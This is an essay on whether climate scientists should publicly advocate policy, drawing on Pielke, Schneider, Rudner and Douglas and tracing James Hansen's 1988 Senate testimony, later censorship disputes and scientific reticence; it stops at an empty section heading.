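# Climate scientists' public advocacy, perceived neutrality, and the comparison with AI researchers

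## What counts as advocacy, and why neutrality is thought to matter

Scientists engage in advocacy when they publicly recommend a policy or course of action, usually in articles, interviews or testimony. Climate scientists have argued about advocacy for decades. Their best-known example is James Hansen, the NASA climatologist who testified to the US Senate in 1988 and was later arrested at protests. AI researchers have been in a similar position since 2023. Many have signed statements about the risk of human extinction, and some have testified to legislatures. Colleagues who object to advocacy often accept that the danger is real, but fear that people who see a scientist campaigning will stop believing the science.

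Activism, meaning marches, campaigns and civil disobedience, is more direct than advocacy. Usage varies somewhat, and *The biospheric emergency calls for scientists to change tactics*, which urges scientists to take up both advocacy and activism, counts even petitioning as activism. Neutrality means taking no side on what should be done. People often confuse it with objectivity, which concerns how someone gathers and judges evidence. *Taking action on developmental toxicity*, an essay on scientists' duties over chemicals that harm children, argues that if the two were the same, scientists would have to stay neutral about whether the earth is flat.

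### From reporting a finding to joining a protest

A scientist who studies sea level can report a finding, for example that the sea at her city will rise by half a metre this century under a given path of emissions. She can explain the consequences, such as that floods which used to be rare would become common. She can recommend a policy, such as a flood barrier or a carbon tax. She can also protest, by marching or blocking a road. Most of the dispute is about recommending and protesting, but it is hard to draw the line between explaining and recommending.

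The climate physicist Tim Palmer distinguished objective statements from value judgements in a comment under Gavin Schmidt's *Science is not value free* (2024), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate. Palmer considers it objective to say that we must cut emissions in order to reduce the risk of extreme weather. This describes what reaching a goal requires, without assuming that we should pursue it. The statement "we must therefore reduce our emissions" does assume that we should, and Palmer thinks climate scientists have no more expertise than anyone else on such value judgements. Palmer believes both statements but would prefer that scientific academies did not make the second.

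In practice people move from relaying research to advocacy. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, define advocacy as a plea intended to persuade others, and contrast it with communication that only relays research. One of the climate scientists they interviewed used a much broader definition, counting even a statement about what people should *understand* as advocacy because it contains a "should".

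Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, places science and advocacy at opposite ends of a continuum instead of drawing a boundary between them. In *The IPCC and finding the balance between science and advocacy*, he explains that three things tend to increase as a scientist moves towards the advocacy end. Personal worldview has more influence on the judgement. Scientific uncertainty grows, because each further step draws on another model or decision process with its own errors. Professional risk also rises, because both colleagues and the public expect scientists to be objective. The sea-level estimate is near the science end, while the advice to build a barrier is much further towards advocacy because it needs cost estimates, forecasts of the city's growth and a view about who should pay.

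But the three need not rise together. A scientist who marches behind a banner asking for lower emissions takes a large professional risk, even though the science behind the demand is rather secure. Writing a sober article in favour of a particular carbon price is less risky but relies on less secure claims. Donner does not say where on the scale anyone should stand, and treats a position as wrong only if it is "assigned by others or chosen without careful reflection."

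### Pielke's four roles

In *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. classified experts by how they affect the choices open to a decision-maker. Pielke describes the scheme again in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*.

The *pure scientist* does research without wanting to be involved in how it is used. An example would be a climatologist who reconstructs medieval droughts from tree rings, publishes the results, and returns to research. Pielke doubts that many such people exist, because funders expect research to be relevant. The *science arbiter* answers only questions that science can answer. The atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon kept close to this role when she declined to say what should be done about climate change, an episode that appears in the Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?*.

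The *issue advocate* tries to narrow the choice, often to one option, as a climate scientist does by calling for a carbon tax. The *honest broker of policy alternatives* tries to clarify or widen the choice. A panel would do this if it compared a carbon tax with emissions trading, nuclear power and adaptation, gave the likely costs and effects of each, and recommended none of them. Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website, which shows customers where they could go and leaves the choice to them.

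Pielke calls advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy but objects to a fifth figure, the *stealth issue advocate*, who argues for a policy while posing as a pure scientist or an arbiter. Such an advocate would typically say, "The science tells us to tax carbon." According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of Pielke's book in Issues in Science and Technology, Pielke has accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, of stealth advocacy.

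Schmidt, who works at NASA, warns that opponents can always make that charge, because every scientist has values and preferences that can be used to dismiss whatever the scientist recommends. Schmidt's answer is to state the values openly, since facts ("is") and values ("ought") together yield a recommendation ("should"). This is a fair warning about how people use the accusation, but it is less of an objection to Pielke, who asks for much the same openness. Pielke also thinks that single scientists can hardly act as arbiters or brokers on heated issues, and that committees do it better.

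### Schneider's double ethical bind

A scientist who has settled on a role still has to decide how much doubt to express in a short interview. Stephen Schneider, a Stanford climatologist, told *Discover* magazine in 1989 that scientists promise the whole truth, with every caveat, but as human beings they also want to reduce the risk of a disaster. He said this requires public support, and therefore media coverage, so they have to offer frightening scenarios and say little about their doubts. Schneider said no formula could solve this "double ethical bind" and that each scientist had to find the balance between being effective and being honest, which he hoped meant being both.

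Critics quoted the middle of this passage for years. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further in *APS News*, the newsletter of the American Physical Society, by attributing to Schneider a sentence Schneider had never said, "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Simon told the editor of the error after the issue had gone to print. Schneider replied in the newsletter that even Simon's corrected version was misleading, because it left out the last line and the phrase "double ethical bind". He wrote that the interview had been a protest against soundbites, and that two remedies had been left out along with the context. Scientists could look for metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. They could also back up each short statement with longer ones, such as editorials, articles and books, that include the caveats.

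The complaint about the invented sentence is right. The rest of the passage is more awkward than Schneider allowed, because describing a balance between effectiveness and honesty suggests that a scientist can give up some honesty to be more effective. Schneider's safer advice was to tell the audience that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific issues, while "what to do" is a choice about values.

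### Values inside the science

That advice assumes that the odds themselves are free of values, an assumption philosophers call the value-free ideal. Under this ideal, scientists can hold opinions, and ethical and political values can influence which problems they study, which experiments they may perform on human beings and what society does with the results. The ideal excludes those values only from the judgement of whether the evidence supports a hypothesis.

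Richard Rudner attacked the ideal at that point in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We want much more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

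A little arithmetic shows how the value judgement gets in. Suppose a scientist must decide whether to warn of a danger that has probability *p* of being real. A false alarm costs 1 unit, a missed danger costs *k* units, and a correct call costs nothing. If she warns, she errs only when there is no danger, so the expected cost is 1 − *p*. If she stays silent, the expected cost is *k* × *p*. Warning is the cheaper course when

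*k* × *p* > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* > 1/(*k* + 1).

If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a warning is justified once the probability of danger exceeds 1/21, a little under 5%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Two scientists who agree about the climate, and both put the probability at 10%, can therefore disagree about whether to warn because they weigh the errors differently. One thinks a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and warns. The other thinks it is 5 times as bad, which raises the threshold to 1/6, or about 17%, and keeps quiet.

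False alarms may also make people less ready to believe the next warning. If this effect doubles the harm of a false alarm, *k* drops from 20 to 10 and the threshold rises to 1/11, about 9%. So whether a scientist is justified in warning early depends partly on how audiences react.

Scientists could avoid the problem by publishing the 10% and letting politicians choose *k*. Rudner replied that stating this probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is correct, which requires the same kind of decision. His reply is logically sound but achieves little, because a value judgement hidden in the choice between 10% and 11% matters much less than one hidden in a yes or a no.

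Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), answers this better by arguing that scientists take such risks long before they have a final probability to report. They choose a level of statistical significance, and a stricter level means fewer false positives and more false negatives. They also decide which doubtful data to keep and which background assumptions to use. Douglas's example is dioxin, a toxic chemical. In the main rat study, animals on the lowest dose had no significant excess of cancers, which might mean that there is a safe threshold. But each dose group held only 50 female rats, too few to detect one extra cancer per hundred rats. A regulator told only that a threshold exists would not know that scientists had risked being wrong by assuming one. Countries that assumed a threshold set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than those that did not, such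 as the United States.

Douglas limits values to helping scientists decide how much evidence is enough. Values never count as evidence, so wanting a claim to be true is no reason to conclude that it is. Ethical values matter very little when a scientist is almost certain or when an error would harm nobody.

In the comment under Schmidt's post, Palmer still defends value-free science as both attainable and desirable. Palmer says some climate modellers hide their models' errors, perhaps because they fear that admitting them would weaken the models' political effect. Palmer's position and Douglas's are closer than their slogans suggest, because this behaviour is just as wrong on Douglas's account, since it lets a political aim decide what the evidence appears to be.

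These arguments do not establish whether a scientist should campaign. The calculation covers her decision to warn, but not whether a carbon tax is better than nuclear power or whether she is the right person to say so. A scientist can accept what Rudner and Douglas argue without ever signing a petition, or hold to the value-free ideal in the laboratory and still march as a citizen. Getting from "science is not free of values" to "scientists should advocate" requires a further premise about what scientists owe to other people, or about what happens when they speak.

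### The case for restraint and the case for speaking out

Tamsin Edwards, a climate scientist then at the University of Bristol, based the case for restraint on the consequences of advocacy. Edwards's *Guardian* article of 31 July 2013, headlined "Climate scientists must not advocate particular policies", centred on the claim that "advocacy by climate scientists has damaged trust in the science" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2013). *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* summarises the reasoning behind this worry: people listen to scientists because they think them impartial, and activism damages that reputation, causing a long-term loss that outweighs the gain.

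Gretchen Goldman replied to Edwards the same day in *Scientists Have a Responsibility to Engage* (2013), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. She argued that climate scientists have the same right as other citizens to express their views. That is true, but it doesn't answer Edwards, because scientists can have the right to do something that seriously harms their colleagues. The reply in Common Dreams made a stronger objection, that Edwards had offered no evidence of damaged trust beyond links to Twitter and blog conversations among a small group of professionals. That objection was fair in 2013, but researchers have since run experiments to test whether advocacy damages trust.

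Ulf Büntgen, a professor of geography at Cambridge, raised concerns about bias in research in a 2024 comment in the journal *npj Climate Action*. In a passage that Schmidt quotes, he writes that "scholars should not have a priori interests in the outcome of their studies", and worries about activists who pretend to be scientists. The student newspaper Varsity also reported his concern that such conduct could make the whole field less academically credible to outsiders.

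Schmidt finds the wording of the first part bizarre. A doctor who works on a vaccine wants it to work, and a climate scientist may well want the seas not to rise. Schmidt accepts the first part only as ordinary advice to beware of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice the evidence one hoped for.

Van Eck, Messling and Hayhoe (2024) published the fullest reply, *Challenging the neutrality myth in climate science and activism*, in the same journal. They argue that activism does not inherently bias science and that value-free science is neither attainable nor desirable. They want scientists to work out which influences of values on communication are acceptable instead of pretending that there are none. They also object that Büntgen never defines climate activism or gives examples of the conduct at issue, and that Büntgen does what Büntgen criticises by passing value judgements in public.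 The missing definitions are a real weakness in the comment. The charge of inconsistency is weaker, because advice to colleagues about how to behave is a value judgement but not a campaign about climate policy.

Anguelovski and colleagues (2025) argue in *The activism responsibility of climate scientists and the value of science-based activism* that activism is both a right and a responsibility, because scientists' expertise and ethical position equip them to change policy. They say that working with evidence makes civic groups more credible, and that science in turn becomes more inclusive and therefore more legitimate to policymakers and society. Malik (2026) similarly argues that claims of neutrality often conceal value judgements, and that scientists do better to declare theirs. The claim about legitimacy is, like Edwards's, a prediction about public reaction, but in the opposite direction.

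### What 47 climate scientists said

The two camps are less clear-cut than the published exchanges suggest. Between April and August 2018, Messling and colleagues interviewed 47 climate specialists, 27 in the United States and 20 in Britain, for an average of just over an hour each. Forty-one were natural scientists, and the other six mainly helped such scientists communicate. The researchers found some interviewees through referrals from others, so the study identifies reasons but does not measure how common each one is. Two of its three authors also wrote the reply to Büntgen, though the study takes no position on whether advocacy is acceptable.

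It found four basic concerns. The two against advocacy were that it biases the science or makes it look biased, and that scientists abuse their authority when they make claims about matters outside their expertise. The two in favor were that someone must defend science against misuse, and that experts and citizens have a duty to warn. The same person could hold several at once. One interviewee, who saw correcting a politician's false claim as part of the job, said, "My job is not to promote climate action, my job is to defend science." Another compared a scientist who keeps quiet to a doctor who does not tell a patient about a cancer.

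Much of what interviewees feared was the reaction of colleagues, more than that of the public. They dreaded losing the support of the people who judge their research, and one described a senior scientist's public attack on a group that the scientist thought had only wanted fame. Several younger scientists wanted to say more but were waiting until they had a reputation to protect them. Some had tried to speak purely as citizens, but it didn't work because journalists had called them for being scientists and audiences heard them as scientists.

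One interviewee was accused of advocating for the other side by staying silent. The study also describes how scientists who mean to stick to the facts can end up advocating. A scientist presents research to officials without recommending a policy, sees no change in policy, concludes that the officials have not understood, and explains again. But the officials may have understood and weighed things differently. By the third explanation, the scientist is pressing for a policy, perhaps without noticing.

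### One moral question and three empirical ones

Surveys cannot settle whether scientists ought to advocate, because that is a moral question. The doctor in the interviewee's comparison should tell the patient about the cancer even if the patient resents it. Likewise, a climatologist who poses as an authority on tax law does something wrong even if nobody notices and trust stays high.

The other questions are empirical: whether advocacy lowers trust in the person who speaks, whether it lowers trust in the field (an effect known as spillover), and whether it changes policy or public opinion. These effects can occur separately. Readers may dismiss one outspoken scientist as a crank and still believe the rest, or they may like the scientist but grow suspicious of a discipline that seems to have an agenda. A scientist can also keep the public's trust without changing policy or anyone's opinion.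 Averages can mislead too, because if one party's trust rises by as much as the other's falls, the mean doesn't change.

Edwards's claim was about trust in the science, so an experiment in which people read one scientist's article and then rate that scientist tests only a related claim. The argument made by Anguelovski and colleagues depends on advocacy increasing the field's legitimacy and changing policy. The argument from a duty to warn requires less, perhaps only a reasonable chance that someone will listen. Evidence that advocacy does not harm trust would remove most of Edwards's case for restraint, but it would not address the objection about abuse of authority.

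## James Hansen, from the 1988 Senate testimony to his arrests

On 23 June 1988, James Hansen, director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York, presented his group's findings on global warming to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. It is the most famous testimony in climate science, and he recommended no policy in it. Most of his campaigning came much later, and police first arrested him at a protest in 2009. Different people objected at each stage, for different reasons.

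### The statement to the Senate

Hansen drew three conclusions in his statement in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (1988). The earth was warmer in 1988 than at any time since instrumental measurements began. The warming was large enough that he could ascribe it to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence". Computer simulations indicated that the greenhouse effect was already changing the odds of extreme events such as summer heat waves.

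To illustrate the third conclusion, Hansen defined a "hot" summer as one as warm as the hottest third of summers between 1950 and 1980, which made the chance of one 33% in that period. In his group's model, the chance for Washington rose to between 55% and 70% by the 1990s, and he put it at 40% to 60% for the late 1980s. The model also tended to produce extra warmth in the Southeast and Midwest, where a severe drought was under way. Hansen called the model an imperfect tool for this purpose and said that nobody could blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect.

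The simulations followed three scenarios for the growth of greenhouse gases. Scenario A was "business as usual", Scenario C assumed "draconian emission cuts" that would end net growth by 2000, and Scenario B lay between them. Hansen treated the cuts in Scenario C as an assumption and did not urge Congress to make them. He asked only for better climate models and more global observations. The senators brought up policy, including Timothy Wirth of Colorado, who wanted the committee to examine how energy policy had contributed to the problem.

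This was close to what Pielke calls a science arbiter, but Hansen did care about the effect. He recalls in his draft memoir chapter *1988* (2021) that he called the environmentalist Rafe Pomerance the day before to ensure good media coverage. He had also prepared a line for the press, which he forgot to use in the hearing and gave to reporters afterwards: "it is time to stop waffling so much". The rest of the sentence called for admitting that the evidence for the greenhouse effect was pretty strong, so he was giving advice about how to describe evidence. Columbia Magazine later reported the line as a demand that *lawmakers* stop waffling and deal with the problem, which turns it into advocacy.

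### How he got to 99 percent

Hansen told the senators that the world had warmed by almost 0.4°C by 1987 compared with the 1950 to 1980 average, and by more than that in 1988. He put the probability of such a warming happening by chance at about 1%, and said he was therefore 99% confident of "a real warming trend".

He did not explain the 1% in his spoken statement, but the memoir supplies the missing number. Global temperature jumps about from year to year, and its standard deviation around the 30-year average (the typical size of these jumps) was 0.13°C. The warming was therefore

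0.4 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 3.1 standard deviations.

If yearly temperatures follow a bell curve, a year that far above the average occurs about once in 1,000 years, and a year that far from it in either direction occurs about once in 500. Hansen's 1% was therefore more cautious than the result of the simplest calculation. RealClimate's *The greenhouse effect is here* (2018) puts the threshold for 99% confidence at about 2.6 standard deviations, which here would be 0.34°C.

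Hansen needed some of that margin because the bell-curve calculation assumes that each year varies independently around a fixed average. Real temperatures drift, because the oceans store heat and one warm year makes the next more likely to be warm. Thirty years of data reveal little about how far the climate might drift by itself over a century. RealClimate's later check avoids this problem by simulating the climate with natural causes only. Observed temperatures have been well outside the 95% range of those simulations since about 1978, including in 1988, when Hansen testified. This supports him if the model, which comes from his old institute, gets natural variability roughly right.

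There is also a logical gap between "chance would produce this warming 1% of the time" and "there is a 1% probability that this warming is chance". The second depends on what one believed beforehand. Suppose someone gave even odds to a real trend before looking at the data, and thought a real trend would produce a year this warm half the time. The probability that chance was responsible is then

(0.5 × 0.01) ÷ (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2%.

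A sceptic who initially gave a real trend only a 10% chance would end up at about 15%. Hansen started with strong expectations because, he writes, he had "insider" information that the known increase in greenhouse gases should have been warming the planet at roughly the observed rate. His 99% figure was reasonable for someone who accepted that physics, but less so for someone who did not.

All of this concerns *detection*, or whether the warming was more than noise. Hansen made a separate claim, with separate evidence, about *attribution*, or what caused the warming. He argued that the warming was about as large as the greenhouse effect should produce, and that the stratosphere was cooling while the ground warmed, as expected from greenhouse gases. He gave no percentage for this claim. On the finer details of the pattern, he said that the signal was "at best just beginning to emerge" and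 that scientists needed more data.

### How newspapers merged the claims

Reports printed in the Press Herald and the Daily Herald gave Hansen only a 1% chance of being wrong in blaming rising temperatures on man-made gases, which moved the number from detecting the warming to attributing it. Even Philip Shabecoff's front-page article in the New York Times, *Global Warming Has Begun, Expert Tells Senate* (1988), attached the 99% to the cause, although it also quoted the "high degree of confidence". Hansen regards Shabecoff's article as the one that got his message right. He has said that he meant both phrases as a lay person would understand them, and a lay person would probably not have distinguished between them.

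A second mistake annoyed him more. Most stories, including those on the television news, reported that he blamed the drought on the greenhouse effect. Almost a year later, a witness was still correcting this impression before a House subcommittee, in testimony given on 4 May 1989 and reprinted by the National Academies Press. Hansen tried to correct it himself on a Sunday news programme with two large dice. The die for the climate of 1951 to 1980 had two red sides for hot summers, and the die for the end of the century had four. The dice illustrated that a warmer climate makes hot summers more likely without causing any particular one.

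Hansen's 1988 statement included caveats about the drought, but most reporters left them out. As a result, many people who judged his credibility that year were judging claims he had not made. Scientists cannot prevent this problem by avoiding advocacy.

### What his colleagues objected to

Hansen's colleagues were much harsher than the senators. At a NASA headquarters meeting on the morning of the hearing, an official said that "no respectable scientist" would claim to have detected man-made warming. Hansen replied that he knew one who was about to make that claim.

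Jerome Namias, a highly respected forecaster, was furious about Hansen's comments on the drought. Hansen had suggested that the Atlantic off the East Coast warms more slowly than the land, and that this steers hot air into the Midwest and Southeast. He now says this was a mistake, because his model did not simulate changes in ocean currents. Later models showed the water along that coast warming more than average. When the geochemist Wally Broecker asked for a written clarification to read at a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences, Hansen refused. He says he did so because Namias wanted him to say there was no connection between the drought and the greenhouse effect, which Hansen did not believe, and because he feared that news of even a minor flaw might undo the good the testimony had done.

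The second reason is more troubling than anything in the testimony. Schneider's "double ethical bind" describes this kind of choice, and Hansen chose effectiveness. The error was small and his main conclusions did not depend on it, but the public can rely on a scientist's plain statements only if he is equally clear when correcting them.

The most widely read criticism came from Richard Kerr, a reporter for *Science*, who attended a workshop on the greenhouse effect in Amherst, Massachusetts, in May 1989. Hansen's testimony was the main item on the agenda. Kerr's article, "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat", appeared on 2 June. All Our Yesterdays' *June 2, 1989* (2022), a post on a climate history blog, calls it a good article with a bad title, and the passages Hansen quotes from it support that judgment. Kerr wrote that the critics objected to Hansen leaving out the qualifications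 that climate modelling required, but did not think him "demonstrably wrong". One scientist told Kerr that in a secret ballot most of the attendees would say greenhouse warming was probably there. Another was bothered that Hansen was telling Congress things the rest were reluctant to say themselves.

Some of the dispute was statistical. Andrew Solow, a statistician, had removed the long-term trend from the temperature record before looking for a human influence, which Hansen considered an arbitrary assumption. Treating the trend as natural drift leaves little to explain, so Hansen's finding depends on counting it as signal.

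Hansen told Kerr that at such a level of signal to noise "anyone can disagree with me". He also argued that his critics had focused on models when his conclusions rested on observations and basic physics. That argument is right about the first conclusion, which needed only temperature measurements, and mostly right about the second. It is wrong about the third, because the odds of a hot summer that he gave the Senate came directly from his group's model.

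Critics also cited a study that had found no warming trend in the contiguous United States since 1895, and said that cities, which are warmer than the countryside, might have distorted the global record. Hansen and Tom Karl, the government's leading expert on temperature records, who had co-written the study, used temperature data to address both criticisms. They found that the contiguous United States, which covers only 1.5% of the globe, had warmed at a rate of 0.26°C per century between 1900 and 1987, about half the global rate.

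Leaving out the caveats may not have made Hansen more believable to the public. *Accommodating Climate Change Science* (Besel, 2013) describes an experiment by Jakob Jensen in which news articles about cancer research earned scientists more trust when they included limitations and hedges. The setting was different, though, and senators have less patience than newspaper readers. The missing caveats clearly hurt Hansen's standing among colleagues, but the damage did not last. The National Academy of Sciences, where Namias had angrily criticized him, elected him a member in 1996.

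### How the projections turned out

Opponents have often judged Hansen by his scenarios. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared them with later temperatures. Scenario B, which Hansen's journal article had called perhaps the most plausible of the three, overestimated the warming between 1988 and 2017 by about 54%.

A projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or because emissions differ from those assumed. To separate the two, the researchers looked at warming per unit of *forcing*, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences add to each square metre of the earth. They divided the temperature change by the change in forcing and multiplied by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Forcing in Scenario B had grown 27% faster than in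 reality, mainly because the scenario had too much methane and too many halocarbons, the family of chemicals that includes the CFCs governments later phased out. On this measure, Scenario B was consistent with the observations.

The two values are consistent within the uncertainty of the comparison, but 1.54 is still about a fifth higher than 1.27. One of the four researchers, Gavin Schmidt, works at Hansen's former institute, though they published their code, so anyone can repeat the analysis.

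The gap has narrowed since. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, gives these trends from 1984 onwards:

| | Warming per decade | Compared with observations |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.23°C | |
| Scenario A | 0.35°C | 52% too high |
| Scenario B | 0.29°C | 26% too high |
| Scenario C | 0.15°C | 35% too low |

In *Hausfather Climate Model Paper Not What It's Cracked up to Be*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, the climatologist and long-standing Hansen critic Patrick Michaels rejected the defence of the model. He pointed out that Hansen had called Scenario A "business as usual". This is fair, since the senators heard that label attached to the fastest warming, and Hansen's spoken statement did not single out Scenario B as the most plausible. But Hansen had never offered just one forecast, and a model of the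 atmosphere cannot predict an international agreement on refrigerants. The errors also do not affect his claim of detection, which did not depend on any scenario. As he had expected, 1988 became the warmest year on record up to then.

### Fame, and a very hot summer

Michael Oppenheimer, who testified on the same panel for the Environmental Defense Fund, said afterwards that he had never seen an environmental issue mature so quickly. Within weeks, according to Columbia Magazine, several members of Congress had sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide. In August, George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to answer the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In a 1981 poll that Besel cites, 38% of Americans said they had heard or read about the greenhouse effect, compared with 79% in 1989.

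That is a rise of 41 percentage points over eight years, but the two polls cannot show how much of it came after the hearing. The weather is another plausible explanation. In the summer of 1988, New York and Washington repeatedly passed 100°F (38°C), the Mississippi fell to a record low, and fires burned through Yellowstone National Park. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in 1992 that this summer turned global warming into a public concern.

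Hansen had testified to Senate committees before, in June 1986 and November 1987, to much less effect. Besel argues from these hearings and the one in 1988 that Hansen had learned to adapt his message to people who were not scientists. This is plausible, but much else changed too. The 1986 hearing also covered the ozone layer, the 1987 hearing took place in cold weather, and the 1988 hearing fell in an election year during a drought. Three hearings are too few to separate the effect of Hansen's message from the effect of these circumstances. Most likely, the heat drew the press to the 1988 hearing and Hansen gave them something definite to report.

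*The hidden history of the global warming crusade* (Fabius Maximus, 2010) reproduces a 2007 interview in which Wirth claimed that his side had made the hearing room hot by opening all the windows the night before, so that the air conditioning would not work. Opponents have repeated the story ever since. But Wirth told it 19 years after the event, and *Kerry accused of exaggerating role as senator in early global warming hearings* (Fox News) reports that the Washington Post's fact-checker later concluded that often-told details of the hearing were false.

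The claim that the organisers picked a date likely to be hot has better support. Wirth's aide David Harwood says so in Grist's *A climate hero*, and Schneider had written the same in a book in 1989. The Post considered the heat a coincidence, according to the notes to David Lipsky's book *The Parrot and the Igloo*. Both can be partly true, since the committee could choose a date in late June but could not ensure record heat. Hansen has no part in the staging in any of these accounts. The window story has still harmed him, because people who want to dismiss his testimony as theatre can quote the senator who ran the hearing.

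### The White House edits of 1989

Hansen was due to testify again on 8 May 1989, to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore. Three days earlier the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews what federal agencies tell Congress, demanded changes to his written text. Hansen (2024), in *Dry Gets Drier, Wet Gets Wetter, Storms Get Stronger*, reproduces them:

- The first was a new paragraph saying that his results were estimates from evolving computer models and not "reliable predictions".
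- The second was a sentence saying that the relative contribution of natural processes and human activities remained unknown. OMB later agreed to exempt CFCs, which are plainly man-made.
- The third was about policy. Hansen had written that many ways of slowing the growth of carbon dioxide made economic sense anyway. OMB changed this to say that any such policy *should* make sense regardless of the greenhouse effect.

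Hansen cut the three passages out with scissors, taped them into a handwritten message and faxed it to Gore's office. He suggested that Gore ask about the first one at the hearing, so that Hansen could say the opinion was OMB's, not his own. The New York Times ran the story on its front page the morning he testified, and OMB confirmed the changes the same day. The White House said it had wanted to avoid the appearance of policy disagreements within the administration, according to a history quoted in All Our Yesterdays' *May 8, 1989* (2026). That reason could explain the third change, but the first two were about science.

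The first change resembled what the scientists in Amherst were asking for, since they too wanted more caveats about models. The main offence was that OMB wanted Hansen to present its doubts as his, when a scientist's caveats are credible because they are the scientist's own. In the hearing transcript, *Climate Surprises*, Hansen (1989) begins by saying that his opinions were his group's scientific conclusions and not necessarily NASA policy.

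The political effect was quick. On the Wednesday after the hearing, the New York Times reported that Bush would call a meeting on global warming. Two days later it reported that the United States now wanted a treaty. In 1992 Bush signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, and the Senate ratified it. Hansen gives Gore much of the credit for using the censorship to put pressure on Bush. In *Losing Earth*, the journalist Nathaniel Rich instead credits discussions between Bush's chief of staff and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency. The order of events fits both accounts. Either way, the pressure came more from the censorship than from Hansen's evidence. Hansen complained that nobody at the hearing paid attention to his new findings on floods and storms.

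There was also a backlash, and by September the environmental scientist and columnist Donella Meadows was collecting headlines such as "High Cost of Greenhouse Hysteria". Meadows (1989) thought it inevitable that a popular issue would become a political one. No survey from that year measured whether the public trusted Hansen more or less after his quarrel with the White House. Hansen had had enough of the public side and resolved to leave it to people like Schneider and Oppenheimer, who enjoyed it more. He went back to research.

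### NASA's press office and the inspector general

Hansen returned to public argument in 2004, when he criticised George W. Bush's administration in a speech in Iowa and said he would vote for the president's opponent, John Kerry. On 6 December 2005 he told a meeting of the American Geophysical Union that warming of two to three degrees could eventually raise the sea by 25 metres. He added that slowing the growth of emissions within the first quarter of the century could prevent it. He said at the start of the talk that the views were his own and not NASA's.

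Two days later a National Public Radio producer asked to interview Hansen. NASA's press office offered his superiors instead, and declined the interview when the producer wanted only Hansen. One press officer warned of "dire consequences" if he went ahead. The New York Times reported the restrictions in January 2006, and 14 senators later asked for an investigation.

The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008) drew on 59 interviews and more than 10,000 pages of documents. It concluded that between late 2004 and early 2006 the headquarters press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" climate science in news releases and media access. In one release, editors did this without stating anything false. Scientists had written that the 2005 ozone hole was the fifth largest on record, and editors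 changed the opening to say that it was smaller than in previous years. NASA had blamed the refused interview on a 24-year-old junior appointee, but the investigators believed him when he said he was following orders.

The NASA Office of Inspector General did not substantiate every accusation. It found no credible evidence that the White House or NASA's leaders had directed the press office, and it found no interference with the research. Hansen feared that budget cuts were punishment, but his institute's spending had risen from $7.5 million in 2003 to $11.8 million in 2006. He also spoke publicly, giving about 20 interviews between December 2005 and February 2006.

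NASA refused the interview partly because it worried that Hansen would discuss policy as well as science. His advocacy had therefore lost him some standing with the press office, but the attempt to restrict him gave him a larger audience. The investigators did not study what the public thought of him. An employer can reasonably want to know who is speaking for it, and the rules NASA adopted in 2006 address that concern better. Scientists may tell journalists their conclusions, and may give personal views if they label them as personal, as Hansen had done at the start of his speech.

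### Scientific reticence

Hansen blamed much of the trouble on his colleagues' caution, and he made this complaint in a 2007 paper, "Scientific reticence and sea level rise". He argued that scientists were more worried about the ice sheets than they were willing to say in print. He recalled testifying in a court case between car makers and the state of California, where the car makers' lawyer challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea could rise by more than a metre this century, and he could not name one on the spot.

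He explained this by incentives, and his memoir gives a short version. Reviewers quickly punish a scientist who cries wolf by rejecting papers and grant proposals, while a scientist who "fiddles while Rome burns" goes unpunished and may even be praised for being careful. In terms of the earlier calculation, a false alarm harms the scientist who raises it, while most of the harm from a missed danger falls on other people. The scientist's threshold for speaking will therefore be higher than is best for society.

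Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer looked for this tendency in climate assessments in a 2013 paper, "Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?" They found that the assessments, particularly the IPCC's, had underestimated several important changes and overestimated others less often. They attributed this to scientific norms such as restraint and dispassion, which can make a dramatic result look suspect even when the evidence for it is good. The paper covers selected cases rather than all predictions, and Oppenheimer had been on the panel with Hansen in 1988. Even so, its findings are hard to reconcile with the charge that the field as a whole exaggerates.

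Sea level projections only partly support Hansen's case. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, leaving out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets. Its 2021 report gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres for very high emissions. The earlier numbers were too low, as Hansen had said. But his 2007 paper also sketched a rise of about five metres by 2095 if ice loss doubled every ten years, which is still far more than most experts expect. Reticence may explain why other scientists say too little, but it does not show that Hansen's much higher figure is right.

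Hansen's advice, like the arguments about inductive risk, concerns how to state evidence. A scientist could follow all of it without protesting at a coal mine.

### Coal, arrests and retirement

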